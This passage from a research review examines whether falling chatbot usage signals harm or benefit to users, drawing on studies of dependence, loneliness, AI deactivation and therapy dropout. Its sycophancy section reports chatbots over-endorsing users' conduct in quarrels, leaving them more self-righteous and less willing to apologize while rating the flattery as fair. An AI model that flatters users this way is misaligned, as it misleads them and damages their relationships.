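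The base rate is high partly because the profiles use only the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking falls from 80 to 79 while sadness rises from 10 to 11 counts as showing signals of dependency, just like someone whose liking falls sharply while sadness rises sharply. Kirk and colleagues checked how far their results depended on the size of the trends, but a company trying to identify people at risk would need a threshold, and nobody has yet set one by following people to see who is harmed.

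Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because people feel sad when a good holiday ends and can crave something without being sad between doses. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good, which changed what the question meant. They were also about to lose a paid routine that 93 percent of them said they had enjoyed. These problems don't undermine the 6-point gap between warm and cold versions, because everyone was paid on the same terms and faced the same ending, but they do make a rising trend in one person hard to interpret.

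Participants' behavior gives some support to the sadness question. At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. About 44 percent said goodbye, and their sadness averaged 66 points, against 36 for those who left. The question therefore measures something that people will give up time for. On average, however, warm versions didn't draw significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye.

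For research on attrition, the most serious gap is that participants didn't choose when to talk. The study set the timetable and paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for completed weeks, and 91 percent of those who started stayed to the end. Low dropout is a strength in a trial of health effects. But because of the schedule and payments, nobody can tell whether the sad participants would have come back on their own, or whether the satiated ones would have left.

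The profiles could still be useful for comparing groups, though they aren't ready to be used for deciding whether a particular user is dependent. If a company gave an update to a random half of its users and asked both halves about liking and wanting each week, the base rate would be much the same in each half, so the difference between them would help show how the update affected liking and wanting. Asking whether people had wished to talk to the chatbot when they couldn't would measure wanting more directly than asking about sadness.

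### Heavy use and loneliness

In the month-long trial, people couldn't talk much more than the schedule required. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave their participants more freedom in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and recorded how long each person spent. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

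In the best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting scores, so the result doesn't just reflect lonelier people using chatbots more. But it is still a correlation, because they didn't assign people to heavy or light use. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might well talk to ChatGPT more and finish the month lonelier, even if the chatting helped. Use averaged only 5.3 minutes a day and the longest was under 28, so "heavy use" here is far less than an evening-long habit.

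The results of random assignment were less clear-cut. People assigned the expressive voice used the chatbot about 40 percent longer than people assigned text, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4. For a given amount of use, they finished slightly less dependent and slightly less lonely, although the benefit of voice diminished among people who talked longest. If longer use caused dependence, they might have been expected to finish more dependent. People assigned personal topics finished a little lonelier but a little less dependent than people who chose their own topics.

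These estimates also don't fully isolate the effect of random assignment, because voice changed how long people talked and Fang and colleagues then held talking time constant. This in effect compares a typical voice user with an unusually talkative text user, and it leaves out any harm that voice does by keeping people talking. The trial does show that minutes can rise for different reasons. An expressive voice raised them across a whole group, while something in people's own lives may have raised them for the heaviest users. Only the second kind of increase was clearly associated with people being worse off.

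The trial also can't show whether ChatGPT helped, because every participant had a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell a little on average over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might explain both changes. Experiments that take the AI away from some people provide the comparison group this trial lacked.

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to find signs of emotional involvement, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. If an update greatly helped or harmed those few users, average retention or loneliness across all users would barely change.

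### Preferring the chatbot that flatters

People may also want to return to a chatbot because of something that does them no good. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them too much. They found that 11 models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than human advice-givers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

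In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Half of them used a sycophantic version. Afterward, these people were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. They also rated the conversation 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for such questions. The other two experiments used invented quarrels in which most people would think the participant's side was wrong, and the effects were in the same direction.

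A company that chose between the two versions by ratings or stated willingness to return would release the sycophantic one. Asking users whether the advice was sound wouldn't correct the mistake, since many described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest.

It is harder to say how bad the consequences were. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, but not whether they felt better or later made up with anyone. An apology also partly benefits the other person, so a user who doesn't apologize has lost out only if the relationship was worth mending. Of the kinds of welfare defined earlier, the study provides evidence about judgment and probably functioning, but not about felt experience.

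The study also compared two extremes. In an earlier version of the paper, posted under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing one chatbot to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They had deliberately chosen ambiguous quarrels, so the second chatbot must have told some people who had done nothing wrong that they had. Part of the one-point difference may come from that chatbot talking people out of a correct opinion. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval.

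The 13 percent figure also comes from a single conversation, and the longer trial suggests that such a preference might weaken. Kirk and colleagues found that steering a model toward warmth also made it much more sycophantic, and their participants liked the warm versions best at the start. Nobody has yet shown whether people tire of sycophancy as they partly tired of warmth.

More generally, Ben Tappin objects in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether a chatbot harms someone depends on what that person would otherwise have done. Instead of consulting a chatbot that criticizes them, people who have quarreled with a sister usually talk to a husband or a friend, who may well take their side more loyally than any chatbot. Even the 49 percent figure comes from comparing chatbots with strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists, who have no friendship to protect. Tappin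 doesn't dispute that the experiments show the effect of more sycophancy compared with less, but argues that they don't show the harm done by adopting sycophantic chatbots.

Tappin illustrates the point with experiments on loneliness. In one, researchers randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities didn't reduce it. The chatbot therefore looks beneficial compared with YouTube and about as helpful as a stranger, but it might look harmful compared with an evening with friends. His other example is Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment. In a four-week trial, people who used it did better than people on a waiting list, but being told to wait may itself make people feel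 worse.

This objection seems right when applied to sweeping claims about what chatbots do to society. It has less force against using such experiments to judge an update, where the right comparison is between the old version and the new. Both Cheng and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues compared versions in this way. The sycophancy experiments have a narrower problem, because no company would release the condemning version. They therefore don't measure the size of the effect of toning down the flattery in a real product.

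When an update drives people away, whether they are worse off depends on what they do instead, which is Tappin's question. A user who leaves a flattering chatbot and starts confiding in a patient friend has probably gained, while one who leaves and broods alone has probably lost, even if the chatbot's advice was poor. This alternative is the outside option in the two-selves model, and Tappin argues that researchers should identify it through time-use diaries, device tracking, and experiments in which people abstain from chatbots. He adds that the alternative may itself change as chatbots spread, since the friend a user would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot.

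### Is "addiction" the right word?

The idea that wanting can outlast liking comes from research on drugs and gambling, and many people describe their own chatbot use as an addiction. Whether that description is accurate affects how to interpret attrition. If heavy users are addicted, a fall in use after an update is probably good news and their protests resemble withdrawal, but if their attachment is ordinary, they may have lost something valuable.

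Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that they defined addiction, dependence, compulsive use and reliance in terms of one another. Some of the studies were about compulsion, some about emotional bonds, and others about students letting AI do their thinking. One was presented as a measure of problematic use but was about cheating and plagiarism. Almost all were surveys, mostly taken at a single point in time, and more than half drew on college or university students. These surveys can show that people who score high on an addiction scale also tend to be lonely or depressed, but not which came first.

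Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, reject the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" because there is too little evidence of people suffering bad consequences or being unable to function. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues later reviewed 12 studies of companionship with robots and chatbots, and concluded that the studies demonstrate neither addiction nor attachment in the strict sense. Addiction would require that people lose control of their use, let it crowd out other things in their lives, or carry on despite real damage. Attachment would require that they want to be near the companion, turn to it in distress, draw on it for the confidence to explore the world, and suffer when separated from it.

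By these standards, the month-long trial couldn't have detected addiction. People can't lose control of a habit when someone else sets the schedule, and ten minutes a day displaces very little. The trial's main measure of wanting covers just one of the four parts of attachment. Kirk and colleagues think heavy use is more likely to displace better ways to spend time than to resemble a severe addiction. They also note that people resisted the highest dose of warmth, whereas a higher dose of a drug usually deepens dependence.

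Other clinicians find the addiction framework useful. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive use as a behavioral addiction that can interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. They rely on emerging clinical observations, which can show that something happens but not how often. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) likens the distress of Replika users who lost the app's erotic role-play to withdrawal, though it says this may not be a diagnosable condition. But bereaved people are distressed too, so distress at a loss can't show whether someone is in withdrawal or grieving.

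Individual users who call themselves addicted may be right, even though, as the skeptics say, nobody has shown chatbot addiction to be a common disorder. The student in Chen and Hiniker's study who was trying to break away from her companion comes close to meeting the strict criteria. Companies and researchers can ask about those criteria without deciding what to call the condition. They can ask users whether they have tried and failed to cut down, whether they have given up other things to make time for the chatbot, and whether they keep using it after it has caused trouble. Someone who answers yes and then stops is much more likely to have benefited from leaving than someone who used the chatbot just as often but never wanted to use it less.

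## What happens to people who stop using AI assistants?

The most direct way to learn whether people are better or worse off without a product is to have a random group of users stop using it and compare them with users who continue. Economists did this with Facebook in 2018. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did it with AI assistants between May and July 2026, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*.

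### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 Americans and enrolled 625. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. They gave the comparison group a one-day break instead of none so that fewer of its members would drop out and the two groups would have similar ideas about the study's purpose.

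A browser extension blocked 36 AI assistant web addresses. It also read the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, so it could detect messages sent from a phone. It couldn't detect other assistants on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants' own reports for those. Among those who finished, 81 percent of the two-week group and 92 percent of the one-day group kept to the rules throughout.

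Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, emotional state and general well-being before the break and four times during the study. In eleven shorter daily surveys, they reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socializing and working. The table shows the differences between the two-week and one-day groups in standard deviations, adjusted for where each group started. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

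| Outcome | During the break | Two weeks after it |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10* | −0.16* |
| In-person interactions | +0.18* | not reported |
| Social support | +0.10* | not reported |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | not reported |
| Emotional state | not significant | +0.08 |
| General well-being | not significant | +0.07 |
| Sense of competence | not significant | +0.18* |
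| Sense of autonomy | not significant | +0.18* |

The effects are small. A fall of 0.10 would move someone from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 46th percentile, and the 95 percent interval runs from almost zero to about 0.19. The two-week group also reported more interactions each day, and the gap grew over the two weeks. The gap in time spent socializing grew too, although its average over the period could be due to chance. Working hours didn't differ measurably.

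When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 42 percent of the answers described an improvement, another 42 percent little or no change, and 9 percent a worse or mixed experience. In about 8 percent of answers, people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for something they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Others credited free time or fewer distractions. People who were socializing more after one week tended to be less lonely after two, which fits the idea that company explains the result. But the researchers did not randomly assign socializing, and someone whose mood lifted for another reason might both go out more and feel less lonely.

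The figure from two weeks after the break is larger, but it comes from a different calculation and from only the 442 people who answered the last survey, so it doesn't show that the benefit grew. Gains in competence and autonomy appeared only in that survey, not at the end of the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such changes may take time to develop, but delayed results like these need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

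People in the two-week group said they were still spending much less time using AI than the comparison group, by 0.43 standard deviations. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT logs, the two-week group spent an average of 68 fewer minutes on it over the following fortnight than before the study, or about five minutes a day, but this change didn't differ significantly from the comparison group's. Participants may have misjudged their use or reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. The self-reports and the logs could also both be right, since the logs covered only ChatGPT and only about half the participants, and were too imprecise to rule out a real fall.

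### From a forced break to an ordinary fall in usage

In OpenAI's data, anyone who kept to the two-week break would have looked like a lost user. The comparison group provides an estimate of W₀, how such people would have fared with almost no interruption. Compared with that group, the two-week group were slightly less lonely and not measurably worse off on any outcome Zhao and colleagues report. A company therefore can't treat a fall in usage alone as evidence of harm, even when something other than waning interest caused it. A return to using ChatGPT doesn't show that people suffered without it either. As far as the logs show, these participants largely went back, although they had been less lonely during the break.

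The minutes people had spent with AI each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell, but people who had had an account longer benefited more from the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of their day. Early adopters may also differ from later users in other ways. Participants estimated their own daily minutes, and errors in those estimates could obscure a real pattern. Still, a company that saw its heaviest users leave couldn't infer from their heavy use that they had lost or gained more than anyone else.

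The experiment doesn't show that falling usage is good news, because it took away every assistant at once. Someone annoyed by a ChatGPT update can switch to a rival the same evening instead of asking a colleague for help, so an ordinary departure may not bring the extra human contact that seems to have helped here.

The participants were also all willing to stop for $40 a week. The experiment left out anyone who refused, which might well include people who talk to ChatGPT every night because nobody else is awake. About 84 percent of those who accepted named productivity as their most frequent use, a fifth had never used AI socially, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3 percent of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. This mostly practical use makes the fall in loneliness more surprising, but it also means the experiment provides little evidence about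 the effects of losing emotional support.

Practical help has value too, and hours worked are a poor measure of it. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to do without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Participants put off tasks, abandoned some, and accepted lower standards in their writing. A private English teacher became nervous after noticing how much longer it took to find materials. Yet several participants felt that the work was more their own. Two turned to other people for help, which they had avoided before because they felt it would burden them, and found them more helpful than the AI. The sample is too small to show how common these effects are, but the diaries record losses that a question about working hours would miss.

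About 14 percent of the two-week group and 26 percent of the one-day group also didn't finish the main study. The rates may have differed because the two-week group had an $80 bonus at stake and the one-day group only $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly doing well, their absence would make the two-week break look more beneficial than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but this adjustment can only account for differences they recorded.

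Finally, an average can hide people who lost something important. If 90 percent of participants became 0.17 standard deviations less lonely and the other 10 percent became 0.5 standard deviations lonelier, average loneliness would still fall by about 0.10 standard deviations. The 9 percent of written answers that described worse or mixed social experiences are consistent with this possibility but don't show that it happened.

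### Does AI take the place of other people?

Researchers call the proposed explanation *social displacement*, meaning that a technology takes up time or meets needs that would otherwise bring people together. If displacement explains the results of the break, adding AI conversations should have the opposite effect. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) tested this in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* by asking a random group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. In the first group, loneliness and depressive feelings rose, life satisfaction fell, and people ate more dinners alone.

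*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment with 12,365 people. Those who talked to the AI enjoyed the conversations but spent less time with friends and family. This is stronger evidence of harm than the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, because it compared them with people living their ordinary lives instead of with users of a colder chatbot. But people who have to discuss their private lives every day may dwell on their problems whoever is listening, and the comparison group had no equivalent daily task. Fréget himself raised rumination as a possible explanation.

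In a smaller trial, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Together, the two experiments suggest that talking to AI may do little harm in itself but still leave people worse off if it replaces time with friends.

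Displacement also requires that users have other people to turn to. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, intense use was associated with low well-being mainly among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in. Such people might gain least from stopping, since they have few other people to talk to, or they might gain most in the long run, if the chatbot is what keeps them from making friends. Talayeh Aledavood, who worked on a study of almost 2,000 Replika users' Reddit posts, favors a view close to the second. In HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, she says that AI companions make human relationships seem more demanding by comparison, and that "over time, people stop reaching out". A two-week break can't show which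 view is right, because making a friend usually takes longer.

### What people asked to be paid to give up Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) went further than Zhao and colleagues' study by examining what users thought Facebook was worth before and after going without it. The researchers had a random group of users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time with friends and family, although they also watched more television alone. They reported higher well-being, knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. Whether they were better off therefore depends partly on how much being informed counts toward a good life.

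Facebook is free, so economists can't use its price to measure its value. Instead, they ask users for the smallest payment they would accept to give it up. That payment fell by 14 percent after users spent four weeks off Facebook, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* These users knew more about life without Facebook than people who had to guess, and Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual methods may overstate how much users gain from it. Similarly, people who say they couldn't do without a chatbot may be describing how strongly they want it, or overestimating what they would lose.

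But even after their price fell by 14 percent, people who felt better without Facebook still wanted substantial compensation to stay off it. They may still have been misjudging their own interests, or Facebook may have given them things that the well-being questions missed, such as news or a way to keep up with distant relatives. Someone who thinks welfare means feeling good will lean toward the first explanation, while someone who thinks it means getting what one wants on reflection will take the remaining price more seriously. The same comparison isn't available for AI assistants, because Zhao and colleagues offered everyone the same $40 a week and don't report whether the amount participants would accept changed.

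Facebook use also stayed well below its earlier level once people were free to return. This is a better sign of healthy disengagement than the initial drop, since these users had recently lived both with and without Facebook and chose to use it less. The ChatGPT logs show no clear lasting drop, possibly because people use assistants for recurring tasks, whereas much Facebook use is habit that a month away can break. The ChatGPT break was also half as long.

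Later and larger experiments found smaller benefits. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who left one of the platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who left it for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Zhao and colleagues adapted this study's design.

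Zhao and colleagues would probably have missed effects of that size. Their estimate for emotional state two weeks after the break was +0.08, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.07 to +0.22, which is compatible with a benefit larger than the one found for Facebook or with a small loss. Their finding of "no measurable change" in mood therefore doesn't show that mood stayed the same. The social media averages also hid differences between people. In exploratory analyses, the Facebook benefit came mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram benefit from women under 25.

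### A year on Character.AI

Researchers decided who would stop in these experiments, but *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people who decided for themselves. The study surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States, then surveyed them again about a year later. Of the 439 who answered the second time, 108 had quit.

Intensity of use was the clearest predictor of who kept using chatbots. Zhang and colleagues measured it with a scale that combined daily time, the number of chatbots a person confided in, and feelings such as being out of touch after time away. Each step up the scale multiplied the odds of continuing by 1.95. If someone with average intensity had a 75 percent chance of continuing, someone one step higher would have about an 85 percent chance, and someone one step lower about 61 percent. Neither using chatbots mainly for companionship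 nor being willing to disclose personal matters predicted who would continue.

The most useful comparison for studying attrition would be between the well-being of the 108 people who quit and the 331 who stayed, but Zhang and colleagues don't make it. They counted the quitters as having zero engagement and analyzed them together with everyone else, then repeated the analysis without them. They also don't report why people left. They had no record of changes to Character.AI during the study, so some of the 108 may have left because of an update. The paper describes this group both as having stopped using Character.AI and as no longer using chatbots, but someone who had moved to ChatGPT would fit only the first description.

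The two versions of the analysis give weak evidence about how the quitters were doing. Among people who stayed, more intense use was associated with lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.12). Adding the quitters at zero use weakened this association to −0.08. It should have strengthened if they had been flourishing, so they may have been doing less well than their lack of use would predict. But the margins of error overlap widely, so this is only a reason to make the direct comparison.

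Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that people who kept up intense use had lower well-being at the end of the year, after adjusting for their well-being at the start. They also spent less time with others in person, which accounted for much of the link. This is what we would expect if use displaced time with others, but the study measured current use, current well-being and time with others in the same survey at the end of the year. As in the trial by Fang and colleagues, a breakup during the year could have affected all three, and adjusting for earlier well-being wouldn't remove its influence.

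Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between chatbot use at the start of the year and well-being at the end once they accounted for current use. When they replaced current use with simulated use for the months in between, its link to well-being was weaker for months closer to the first survey. Recent use may matter more than past use, or people may turn to chatbots when they feel bad. Two surveys aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

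Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months and found some support for social chatbot use and loneliness influencing each other. With a single question about emotional isolation as the measure of loneliness, increases in chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. They describe the analyses as exploratory and urge caution. If both effects are real, the users with the lowest well-being may include people the chatbot has harmed and people who came to it because they were already struggling, and losing it would affect the two groups differently.

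Missing participants add to the uncertainty. About 60 percent of the original sample had left the recruitment website and could not be contacted, and those who returned had used Character.AI less intensely and had lower well-being at the start. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but comparing these raw averages is misleading because the first includes hundreds of happier people who never answered again.

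### People who rely on a companion or support chatbot

No experiment appears to have taken a companion or mental-health chatbot away from a random group of people who depended on it and compared them with similar people who kept it. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on such losses, most of which covers losses caused by a company's decision. One study collected written responses from 58 users around the time the companion app Soulmate closed, and another examined families whose children lost a robot called Moxie. One experiment cited in the review did end people's interactions with an AI, and found that a warning reduced the feeling of loss, especially among those who were more attached. But it compared two ways of ending an interaction, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off continuing.

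Researchers who suspect that losing a chatbot would put someone in danger can't ethically take it away to find out, and the people who depend on it most are the least likely to volunteer. Companies face no such barrier to withdrawing a product, and four of the 11 complete withdrawals that Do and colleagues list involved products for children or people with health needs, including the mental-health chatbot Woebot. But each withdrawal removed support from all users at once, leaving no similar group who kept the product for comparison.

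## When does leaving mean that the support worked?

Psychotherapists began studying people who stop using support long before chatbot companies did. Many clients also fill in a symptom questionnaire at the start and end of therapy, which gives researchers evidence that usage logs lack and lets them check whether people who left early had recovered.

### Two explanations for short courses of therapy

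On the *dose-effect* view, every session of therapy does some good, though less than the one before. The literature review *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?* traces the idea to a 1986 analysis in which about half of patients had measurably improved by eight sessions and about three-quarters by 26. On this view, anyone who quits after three sessions has probably left too soon. Critics thought even those figures were optimistic. They found that in everyday practice, patients averaged five sessions and only a fifth improved.

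On the *good-enough-level* view, people stay until they feel well enough and then stop. In *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions*, Payne, Stringer and colleagues (2025) distinguish between the length of therapy causing improvement and depending on it. If people who improve quickly also leave quickly, early leavers should be doing at least as well as everyone else, and those who stay longest will be the hardest to help.

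A curve showing how many people have improved by each session can't show whether later sessions do less good. Suppose each of 90 clients improves at a steady rate and leaves on recovering, which takes 30 of them two sessions, another 30 six and the last 30 fourteen. A third have recovered by session two, two-thirds by session six and all by session fourteen. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens, as the dose-effect view predicts, even though each client's later sessions helped as much as the earlier ones. The curve also seems to imply that a client who left after two sessions had a one-in-three chance of being well, but all 30 who left then had recovered.

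*Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration* (Barkham, Connell and colleagues, 2006) suggested that the older curves might have arisen in this way. Among 1,472 British clients who started therapy with scores in the clinical range, 88 percent of those who attended one session had recovered by the end, compared with 62 percent of those who attended twelve. But these clients had agreed the ending with their therapist and filled in a final questionnaire, so the figures leave out people who stopped turning up, who most resemble users who delete an app.

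Official registers can include people who leave without saying why. *Sick leave patterns before and after commencement of psychological therapy* compared people in therapy with a control group on whether they took more than 14 days of sick leave in a six-month period. One to two years after starting, people who had had only one or two sessions were doing better than the control group, after adjusting for each group's starting point. Those who had had more than twelve were doing worse, with odds of long sick leave about 1.5 to 2.1 times as high. This is probably because people with harder problems had more therapy, a difference the researchers' statistical adjustments didn't remove, rather than because therapy made them ill.

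Payne and colleagues call the evidence on the two views equivocal. Routine records have no comparison group, so they can't show what one more session would have done for someone who left. A client may reach a level that feels good enough and still have more to gain.

### Asking people why they stopped

Findings about "dropouts" also depend on how a study defines them. *Client predictors of therapy dropout in a primary care setting* lists three definitions: attending few sessions, stopping before recovery, and stopping without the therapist's agreement. A study that uses the second definition will find that dropouts do badly, because it excludes everyone who recovered before leaving.

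People who leave therapy early improve on average, but less than others. In *Disentangling the Therapist Effect*, dropouts' scores improved by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 for all clients with scores from the start and end of therapy. The gap was wider in *Outpatient Psychotherapy Improves Symptoms and Reduces Health Care Costs*, although people who completed therapy had about twice as many sessions as those who quit over problems with the therapy. Yet depression fell slightly more among people who quit over these problems than among those who left for a neutral reason, such as moving house.

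*'I Just Stopped Going'* (O'Keeffe, Martin and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 32 depressed teenagers who had stopped therapy without their therapist's agreement during a British trial of three treatments. Eighteen had stopped because therapy wasn't helping. Ten felt better and saw no need to go on. The other four had lives too unsettled for regular appointments, for example because they had no stable home. O'Keeffe and colleagues left out these four, who were too few to include, when they followed the teenagers' depression scores and compared them with those of 67 teenagers who had completed treatment. Higher scores mean worse depression.

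| | Start | 36 weeks | 52 weeks | 86 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed treatment (67) | 45.7 | 26.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 |
| Left because they felt better (10) | 47.1 | 17.2 | 13.7 | 12.8 |
| Left dissatisfied (18) | 47.7 | 33.6 | 28.3 | 20.4 |

At 36 weeks, the two groups of leavers were 16 points apart, the only statistically significant difference between groups in the table. Together, the 28 leavers averaged 27.7, close to the 26.2 of those who completed treatment. A clinic that compared all its leavers with all its completers would have concluded that leaving early made little difference. The two groups of leavers had nearly identical starting scores, so those scores wouldn't have helped the clinic tell them apart.

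By 86 weeks, the dissatisfied leavers had caught up with the completers. The leavers may have lost several months of feeling better, but a sample of 18 gives only a rough estimate, and the trial had no untreated group to show how many would have recovered anyway.

Therapists often didn't know why their clients had left. One 13-year-old, whom the paper calls Fiona, told interviewers that she had hated sitting in silence with her therapist and found the sessions pointless. Her therapist said Fiona had believed she was better. Some of the teenagers said they hadn't felt comfortable criticizing the therapy to their therapist. People may be more frank with software, but a company that asks departing users why they are leaving can't assume that their answers are complete.

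The proportion of satisfied leavers also varied greatly with the treatment. Of the 18 people who left the two more structured treatments, 9 had got what they needed, but only 1 of the 14 who left psychoanalytic therapy had. A chatbot company therefore can't apply a standard rate from therapy to its own lost users. For some conditions, leaving is a much worse sign. *A 10-year follow-up study of completers versus dropouts* traced 46 people who had started group therapy for eating disorders. Ten years later, 30 of the 36 completers had a good outcome, and none of the 10 dropouts did. The researchers couldn't trace seven other dropouts.

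### People who leave online programs

Online health programs lose people even faster than therapists do. *The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) is named for the observation that in any trial of such a program, a substantial proportion of people stop using it or leave the trial. Eysenbach wanted researchers to study these losses instead of glossing over them. *Attrition Revisited* explains that he distinguished *nonusage attrition*, when people stop using the program, from *dropout attrition*, when they stop answering the researchers' questionnaires. When the same people do both, the researchers can't tell how they are doing.

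Christensen and Mackinnon (2006), in *The Law of Attrition Revisited*, objected that stopping need not mean failure. They wrote that many young people don't recognize "lousy feelings" as depression or anxiety, and that a brief visit to a website can help them identify the problem. One module may be all these visitors wanted. They concluded that "dropouts may well be e-attainers", meaning people who leave an online program because they got what they came for.

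Christensen and Mackinnon's own example was MoodGYM, an online mental-health program with five modules. People who had committed to all five tended to continue for longer, but almost everyone in every group had stopped after the third. They didn't report whether those who stopped had improved, so the e-attainer was a hypothesis, and a convenient one for anyone whose program loses most of its users. In a reply also titled *The Law of Attrition Revisited*, Eysenbach (2006) remarked that researchers sometimes seemed to hide high attrition because they feared journals would reject their papers.

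Much early leaving is probably neither success nor failure. *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies* (2019) examined studies that collected health data through apps from about 100,000 people. In the median study, 55 percent of participants gave up within a week, typically after a single day. In a day, people can decide that an app isn't worth the trouble, and perhaps name a bad mood, but they seldom recover from anything that quickly.

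### Five ways of using Ash

The mental-health chatbot Ash loses users at a similar rate. In *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*, Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026) described each user by eight measures of behavior and used the k-means algorithm to sort similar users into five groups. The analyst sets the number of groups, so five is partly a choice. The last column of the table shows how many people from each group would appear in a perfectly representative sample of 298, the number of users who completed depression and anxiety questionnaires at the start and again three weeks later.

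| Usage pattern | Share of users | Approximate number | Expected among 298 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Dropouts | 52.2% | 53,600 | 156 |
| Weekly Users | 25.3% | 26,000 | 75 |
| Concentrated Users | 16.8% | 17,300 | 50 |
| Intensive Users | 4.1% | 4,200 | 12 |
| Power Users | 1.6% | 1,600 | 5 |

Among the 298 people, depression fell by 0.51 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.57. Depression fell further among those who used Ash more. Wolfe and colleagues found the same pattern among 23,813 people whose depression scores they estimated with a model, with improvements from 0.13 for Early Dropouts to 0.54 for Power Users. But people who used Ash in shorter bursts also improved, according to *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, a later study by some of the same researchers. Wolfe and colleagues warn against treating the number of sessions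 as the main measure of engagement.

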